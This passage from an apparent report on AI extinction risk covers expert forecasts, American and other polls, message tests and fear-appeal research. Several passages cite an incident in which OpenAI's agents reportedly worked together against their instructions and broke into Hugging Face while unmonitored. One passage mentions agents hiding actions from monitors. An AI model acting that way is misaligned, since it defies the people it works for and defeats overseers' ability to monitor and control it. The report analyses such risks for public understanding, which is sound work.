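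Alexander is right that the argument for risk doesn't need a perfect definition of intelligence, but Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a design for a virus would probably fail in practice, because making one requires getting so many details right. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter AI could trick people into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. This explains how an AI might get experiments done, but not how it would overcome the difficulties Xing describes.

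Forecasters who expect slow progress give low estimates for a simpler reason. They think there is more time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, by 2050. But the institute's superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger impact than they once did. Their most common answer used to be that AI would be the technology of the decade, and by 2026 it was that AI would be the technology of the century.

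More discussion doesn't necessarily bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters spent four months in 2022 exchanging arguments, with incentives to be persuasive, and neither side changed the other's views much.

### What 2026 did to each side

In 2025 the doubters seemed to be winning the debate. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, and Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* describes how two of President Trump's AI advisers declared the pessimists wrong. By September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, the pessimists were central to the debate again.

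The jump in mathematics scores and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up are strong evidence against the view that AI had stalled, but weaker evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people from both camps agreed that AI would probably reach the top of existing tests by 2028 but would keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The high scores fit that prediction, and so does the amount of help that OpenAI's agents still needed with longer tasks.

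Both sides can also cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence. People worried about catastrophe can say it showed that hundreds of agents could work together against their instructions. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests and had missed earlier warnings, so ordinary security might have prevented the attack. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides draw different conclusions because sceptics expect companies to learn from such failures, while the worried expect more capable systems to get past the improved security. At an AI conference that autumn, one leader of an AI company said the incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control of AI (Pariser, 2026, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*).

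Neither AI Impacts nor FRI has published a repeat of its catastrophe questions since that summer, so nobody knows how much expert opinion has shifted. In November, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported on a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, who were divided as usual. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%. Some respondents thought it was low, and others said too little was known to give a number.

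### What a non-expert can reasonably do

Neither laypeople nor experts can work out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, but many of the claims behind the numbers are easier to check. If agents can reliably do weeks of ordinary office work without help in 2027, the prediction that they will routinely fail until 2029 will have been wrong. If OpenAI still has no automated researcher well after its target of March 2028, that would be some evidence for slower progress. Forecasts of smaller disasters can also be used to test people's judgement. For example, FRI's figures imply roughly a 30% chance by 2035 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

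It also helps to ask what would change a person's mind. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that predictions of extinction are too vague to disprove. The criticism is fair for a bare percentage, but much less so for the claim that agents will hide their actions from monitors, which researchers can test. It also applies to anyone who says that nothing could raise their estimate above zero.

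Incentives affect which opinions people hear. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that talk of doom helps AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers of an interview series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade Research, the campaign group behind the series, found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. People who doubt the risk have interests too. David Sacks, one of the advisers who declared the pessimists wrong, was a technology investor before he joined the government, and Hanania's article on which experts to trust carried a paid advertisement for an AI company.

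A person's incentives are a reason to give their unsupported opinions less weight, but those incentives don't make their arguments wrong. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that people who warn of extinction may be sincere and still mistaken.

### When a small chance justifies precaution

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are urgent even if there is only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will build technology that humanity might not survive. Many people reason the same way when they insure their homes against a fire they don't expect, because they couldn't afford the loss.

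Suppose a rule that makes companies monitor their AI agents costs $10 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of everyone dying in that time from 1% to 0.9%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the rule would save 8.3 million lives on average, at about $1,200 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more to prevent a death on the roads.

But this reasoning can justify almost anything. If the possible loss is large enough, action seems necessary even when the probability is tiny and invented, and a government could use the same calculation to justify preparing for an alien invasion. Critics compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however unlikely. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that governments have limited money and that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy.

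The reasoning can support opposite policies. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that holding back AI might deprive people of tools against pandemics, asteroids and climate change, which also threaten huge numbers of lives. Someone could assume in the monitoring calculation that slower progress adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and conclude that governments should speed AI up.

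However large the danger, a person who proposes a precaution needs some reason to think it will reduce that danger. In the monitoring example, the argument depends on the fall from 1% to 0.9%, which nobody has measured. OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack suggests that monitoring would lower the risk, but not by how much.

Precautions are also easier to defend if they would be worth having anyway, because both people who believe the extinction forecasts and people who doubt them can support them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those forecasts but still think governments spend far too little on protection from disasters. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries.

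A worldwide ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify, because it would restrict people's freedom and might give up large benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't impose such sacrifices on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their standard is demanding, since governments often have to act before everyone agrees. Still, someone who wants a ban needs to show more than a 1% chance of disaster, and to explain why countries would obey the ban and why a less drastic measure wouldn't be enough.

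## What the public believes and which messages change minds

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and about a quarter think it is likely to wipe out humanity, but very few treat it as a leading political issue. A person can be very worried about AI and still consider many other issues more important.

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

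That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction gave AI that priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so the comparison is approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made surprisingly little difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

These voters may still care about AI. Someone who is behind on the rent and looking after a sick parent may have no room for it in a list of two issues. Others may feel helpless. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to AI: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

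### How pollsters measure priorities

Salience matters because politicians pay most attention to voters who will reward or punish them over an issue. Suppose 700 of a politician's 1,000 constituents want stricter AI rules and 200 oppose them. If 10 of the supporters and 30 of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, backing the rules gains her 10 votes and loses her 30. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the public gives an issue little weight, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens.

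Pollsters can measure salience by asking people to name the most important problems in their own words or to choose a few from a list. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December poll about Americans' priorities for the coming year, used the first method and found that 71% mentioned at least one economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care.

Voters can want AI regulated without wanting Congress to deal with it first. In May, Navigator Research (2026), an American polling project that advises advocates, asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which issue Congress should put first, and 44% chose the cost of living or the economy. Its earlier nationwide poll for *2025 Wrapped* (Navigator Research, 2025) also found the cost of living among voters' top priorities, alongside jobs, health care and pensions. In the same month as that nationwide poll, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell,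 Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported strong support in both parties for more regulation of AI.

AI was a low priority outside the United States too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center still titled its report on the American midterm elections *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*. All this evidence predates the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

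Some polls rank issues without measuring their salience. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks each fear by how many people say they are afraid or very afraid of it. "AI harming the political process" came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. A correspondent on Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) called the results "really like a priority list", but a respondent can be afraid of everything on the list.

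The margin of error also leaves the ranking's order from third to tenth place uncertain, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026). This was the first year that Chapman asked about AI, so AI's first appearance in the top ten doesn't show that fear of it has grown.

### What four polls found in September 2026

Four national polls asked Americans about AI within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Quinnipiac University ran one of them (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Politico commissioned another from the London firm Public First (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Reuters worked with Ipsos (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), and CBS worked with YouGov (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

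| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Politico and Public First | 2,064 US adults online, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
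| Reuters and Ipsos | 1,277 US adults online, to 20 September | Have AI companies done too little to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have |
| CBS and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September | Will AI act on its own to harm people, and will people use it to harm others? | Most worry about the first, and even more worry about the second |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. Quinnipiac and Reuters both found 73%, but on different questions. A person could tell Reuters that AI companies have been careless about scams and job losses without thinking that anyone will die.

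Quinnipiac's question is easy to agree with, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people feel strongly.

In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised this as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", although 37% of respondents had chosen a stronger answer. Nobody knows what probability respondents meant by "moderate", which might be 2% for one person and 40% for another.

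Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The CBS poll found the same order. This suggests that a speaker who starts with misuse will be addressing what more of the audience already fears. Quinnipiac made respondents choose, though, so those who chose misuse may also worry about loss of control.

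### Support for a pause depends on the question

American support for pausing AI development ranges from very low to nearly two-thirds, depending on the question. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause, found that just under two-thirds wanted to stop immediately until someone proved that advanced AI was safe. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted to stop until developers' systems could be evaluated for safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

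Much of this variation probably depends on whether a survey offers a middle option. People who want more caution will choose a pause over carrying on as before, but many of them prefer a slowdown if it is offered. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), from an Australian campaign, found a similar pattern. Most people preferred a balance of safety and innovation, but without that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones.

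Campaigners have a reason to choose the poll wording that gets the most support, but pollsters without a campaign to run also find strong support for caution. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

Competition with China complicates public opinion on AI safety. When Reuters asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. CBS found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. People can want to beat China and still care more about safety, but a politician could quote either result and ignore the other.

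Many of these opinions are also untested. Only 9% of Australians in the Minderoo research had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute. Support for a rule that people first heard about from a pollster may fall once opponents explain its drawbacks.

### Differences between parties, ages and countries

Liberals have become much more worried about AI causing human extinction since 2023, while conservatives have hardly changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, and the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

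Democrats used to trust AI more than Republicans did. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. One possible reason is that President Trump has argued for developing AI quickly, so people's opinions of AI may partly depend on their opinions of him.

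The left and right differ less on some questions. In Politico's poll, 17% of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although 26% of the left saw a "significant" risk, compared with 17% of the right. CBS found that views did not closely follow party. A later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Fortune reports that most people in both parties nonetheless wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Social innovators who work with people of different political views can therefore find common ground on those aims.

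Younger people seem more worried than older people in the United States but less worried in Russia. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. In November 2026 the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears "definitely justified", 41% "rather justified", and 31% exaggerated. Among Russians over 60, 68% thought the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29.

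Frequent users of AI are somewhat less afraid of it. In the Chapman survey of 1,221 adults, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Using AI might reassure people, or worried people might avoid it. Even so, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI.

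### Opinion before and after the summer

Many Americans were already against AI before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed. In February and March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. It also found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters at about the same time, covered by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

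Among Americans who gave an opinion, the share who said AI is developing too fast changed little between March (67%) and October (65%). The overall figures differ more because 15% of people in the March poll said they were unsure, while almost everyone in the October poll gave an opinion. Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people in March and found that 57% chose "too fast". The Associated Press asked a similar question in October and found 64%, which became the best-known figure from that autumn.

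Other comparisons show small changes at most. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error.

The evidence of a longer trend is clearer. In Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. None of these changes is specifically about extinction, but they suggest people have become more receptive to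 criticism of AI in general.

### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

Polls show what people think but not which messages would change their minds or make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks. Their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

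The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested the messages online with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from giving every message a high mark, which they often do when they rate messages one at a time. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw a message 100 times and picked it as best 40 times and worst 10 times, it would score 0.3. A message picked as best and worst equally often would score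 zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest in the test, followed by those about children. The three messages about children performed more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Participants more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall.

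In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Fourth is still a poor result, but an organisation that works with students might want to run its own test before dropping the subject.

Three messages are also too few to represent everything a campaigner could say about extinction, and a different set might have done better or worse. In the mental health theme, for example, one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the theme's average, while the other two averaged about zero.

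The message about jobs was the most compelling of the four, but it may lead people to retrain rather than contact their representatives. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Even a successful campaign about jobs or children might not reduce existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. A campaigner who is mainly concerned about extinction would need to ask for audits, safety tests and whistleblower protection from the start.

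### What happened when campaigners had a real incident to describe

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested longer arguments on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they react to each part of a script. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the number of participants.

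The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Quinnipiac later found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests one reason why such warnings might fail.

Engagious then replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the second round, in August, most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed them as scaremongering.

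The script began with problems people already knew about, such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved to the story of the attack, the possibility that people or AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and finally specific rules. This order was meant to earn the audience's trust before asking them to imagine anything worse. Participants had supported the proposed rules in the first round too, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction to win their support for a safety law.

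Conservatives responded better to specific measures, such as a way to switch off AI in a crisis, than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Explaining why AI is dangerous would not answer either group's objection.

The test can't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. More news about AI had also come out in the meantime. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but they are useful for finding out why an argument fails.

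Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress. Participants found many of its arguments weak and didn't believe its promises about health, food and economic growth, but companies with large advertising budgets might make a better case. Anyone who plans to use the safety script should test it against the strongest reply they can find, preferably one written by somebody who believes it.

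### A talk that raised people's estimates

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was helping to assess the effect of his own talk.

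About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50% to 70%. The question included the assumption that nobody outside the companies did much to impede them, which probably raised the estimates.

The median estimate rose by 20 percentage points, but the average rose by only about six, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. The median rose by much more than the average because people chose from broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of another. A few people moving up from the lower band were enough to shift it.

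The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These groups are very small, but it makes sense that an argument has less effect on someone who has heard it many times.

The people who chose to attend Soares's talk were also not typical of the public, or even of their own university. Before he spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 2023 poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 70% agreement with the same statement, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%.

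Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the average change would look larger than it was. Some people who completed both may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, even though the survey was anonymous.

Two older experiments found effects in broader samples. In one, described in Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an advocacy group showed 500 American and Dutch adults news articles or videos about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory says over 90% hadn't mentioned AI when asked beforehand to list three possible causes of extinction. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since far more people have heard that AI might cause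 extinction.

The average increase of about seven points was close to Harvard's, although the two audiences started at very different levels. In both studies, the researchers asked again immediately afterwards and had no comparison group that saw something unrelated. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of the initial effect lasted. If that applied here, the lasting increase would be three or four points.

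In the other experiment, led by an honours student, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about one identifiable victim increased it more than versions that gave statistics. The most compelling was an invented story about a person killed by a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. So a future danger can hold people's attention if they can picture it happening to someone.

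### Why the results seem to conflict

Extinction came last in a MaxDiff test, but a talk about extinction changed minds in another test. These results can both be true because MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer, while a survey before and after a talk measures how much one message changes their answers.

Suppose a charity tests the same four messages in two towns, and we know how many people in each town would sign a petition after reading each message.

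| Message | Would sign in the first town | Would sign in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 16% |
| Children | 35% | 11% |
| Weapons | 30% | 6% |
| Extinction | 25% | 1% |

People in both towns could rank the messages in the same order, with extinction last, even if the extinction message would persuade a quarter of the people in the first town and almost nobody in the second. The charity could learn from MaxDiff that it should start with jobs in both towns, but not whether the extinction message was also worth using.

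The audiences also differed in how much time they had and why they were listening. Trippenbach's participants compared short lines on a screen, and many presumably had no particular interest in AI. Soares had an hour with people who had come to hear him. The first test is probably more useful to a campaigner writing a leaflet, and the second to someone planning a public lecture.

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their test in October 2025, before anyone could point to a case like the Hugging Face attack. Engagious could cite one, and it found that a real event made the abstract danger easier to believe. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, since Engagious didn't ask people to rank extinction against jobs. Repeating the MaxDiff test with a message about the attack would show whether an incident can make extinction rank higher.

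None of these tests recorded whether people acted afterwards. People may never sign a petition after picking the message most likely to make them sign, and those who raise their estimate from 50% to 70% may not act differently. In The Argument's poll, voters who already thought extinction likely made AI a priority hardly more often than others did, which is a particular reason to doubt that changing people's beliefs leads them to act.

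A social organisation with a mailing list can test directly which messages get people to act. For example, a charity with 2,000 supporters could divide them at random into two groups of 1,000 and send each group a different email about the same petition. If 60 people sign after an email about jobs and 40 sign after one about extinction, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25. With 100 people in each group, 6 signatures against 4 would be almost no evidence that one email works better. The charity could then count how many signers from each group come to a meeting a month later, because the email that collects more signatures may not bring more people to the meeting.

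## Fear, distrust and the charge of distraction

Many people who think AI could kill everyone do nothing about it. Research on fear appeals (messages that describe a danger to get people to act) suggests this may be partly because they feel nothing they do would help.

### Why frightened people act or turn away

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which a person who hears a warning judges how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. To decide that they can, they need to believe that the recommended action works ("response efficacy") and that they can carry it out ("self-efficacy"). Someone who trusts the tetanus vaccine but is too afraid of needles to have it lacks only self-efficacy.

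When people think a threat is serious and feel able to deal with it, they try to control the danger, for example by booking a vaccination. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, play down the threat or reject the message, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. The truck driver who told Fortune that he could do nothing to control AI may be close to responding this way, and a more vivid account of superintelligence probably wouldn't help him.

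On average, though, frightening messages do work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups, with over 27,000 people in total. Compared with the comparison groups, people who saw frightening messages shifted their attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who saw the frightening message was closer to doing what it recommended than about 61% of the comparison group, up from the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

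Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, counted only intentions and behaviour, and found a similar average.

| Type of message | Analysis | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 |
| Says the action works or that people can do it | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Says neither | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.21 |
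| Asks for a one-off action | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Asks for a repeated action | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.21 |
| Very frightening, compared with moderately frightening | Tannenbaum and colleagues | −0.05 (no clear difference) |
| All frightening messages | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.31 |
| Says the action works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 |
| Doesn't say whether the action works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.18 |
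| About the environment or society | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.06 |

These results support a weak version of Witte's model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the most defensive reactions when a strong warning came with little reassurance that people could act. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message that backfired on average, even without such reassurance.

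Researchers disagree about whether it matters more to reassure people that an action works or that they are able to take it. Bigsby and Albarracín found a benefit only from saying that the action works, while *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a more sceptical review of six meta-analyses, puts more weight on people's confidence in their own ability. Only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection varied the two separately, so a campaigner should probably offer both kinds of reassurance.

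About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. A vaccine protects the person who has it, but a letter to a politician protects people only if many others also write and the government then acts. Messages about the environment or society are therefore a closer comparison for messages about AI risk, and they had a tiny effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for those subjects (0.24), perhaps partly because they also counted changes in attitude.

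Even in health, researchers know much less about what people do after seeing a frightening message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

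Trippenbach and colleagues have another explanation for why talk of extinction fails to mobilise people. They draw on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. If so, most people would dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, they rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that people who have thought about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a set of failed attempts to reproduce such effects. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) reports a failure to reproduce a related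 result with 128 volunteers.

Journals may have made the theory look stronger by publishing mostly successful experiments. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results from studies that reminded people of both death and a social norm. The average effect was 0.34 on a scale similar to d, but corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

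Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory on actual warnings, 89 of which used the word "death", and its predictions failed there too. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They explain that audiences at the time could draw on memories of the Second World War. That explanation fits their separate point that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, but the film's success is in tension with the claim that reminders of death put people off.

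The extinction message still came last in their test, whatever the reason. But the evidence gives speakers little reason to avoid mentioning death, and more reason to worry about leaving the audience with nothing they can do.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms of AI were already happening and came from the choices of companies, which exploited workers and concentrated power. They said attention to imaginary future machines let those companies escape responsibility. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American that year. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

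Some critics add that these discussions are mostly about the future of rich people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction is the most important risk when misinformation is already doing damage in countries such as Kenya. It also cites a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, although the Lords accepted that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

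Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to public concern. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, some participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential-threat headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how these headlines affected opinions about present harms, compared with the control group.

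| Experiment in 2024 | Question about present harms | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 Americans | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May, 3,000 Americans and Britons | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| May, same people | How big would their impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| June, 4,800 Americans | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
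| June, same people | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| June, same people | How big would their impact be? (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi planned 69 tests, and three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants also still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or misinformation.

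The experiments don't show whether the same is true of money or laws. A person can rate two problems as very serious, but money that a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. Suppose its trustees move £400,000 from a group that helps people wrongly refused benefits to a laboratory that studies loss of control. The group would have to dismiss staff, even though a survey might find the trustees as concerned about wrongful refusals as before. To test this part of the charge, researchers would need to follow grants, academic posts and parliamentary time over several years.

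Some people who fear extinction have the opposite concern. The commentator Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, worries that a popular movement about everyday harms would push existential risk out of legislation. Either side could be right about a particular bill, so it is worth checking whether a proposed rule, such as independent testing, covers both everyday harms and existential risk.

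### Are the warnings publicity or a rich donors' project?

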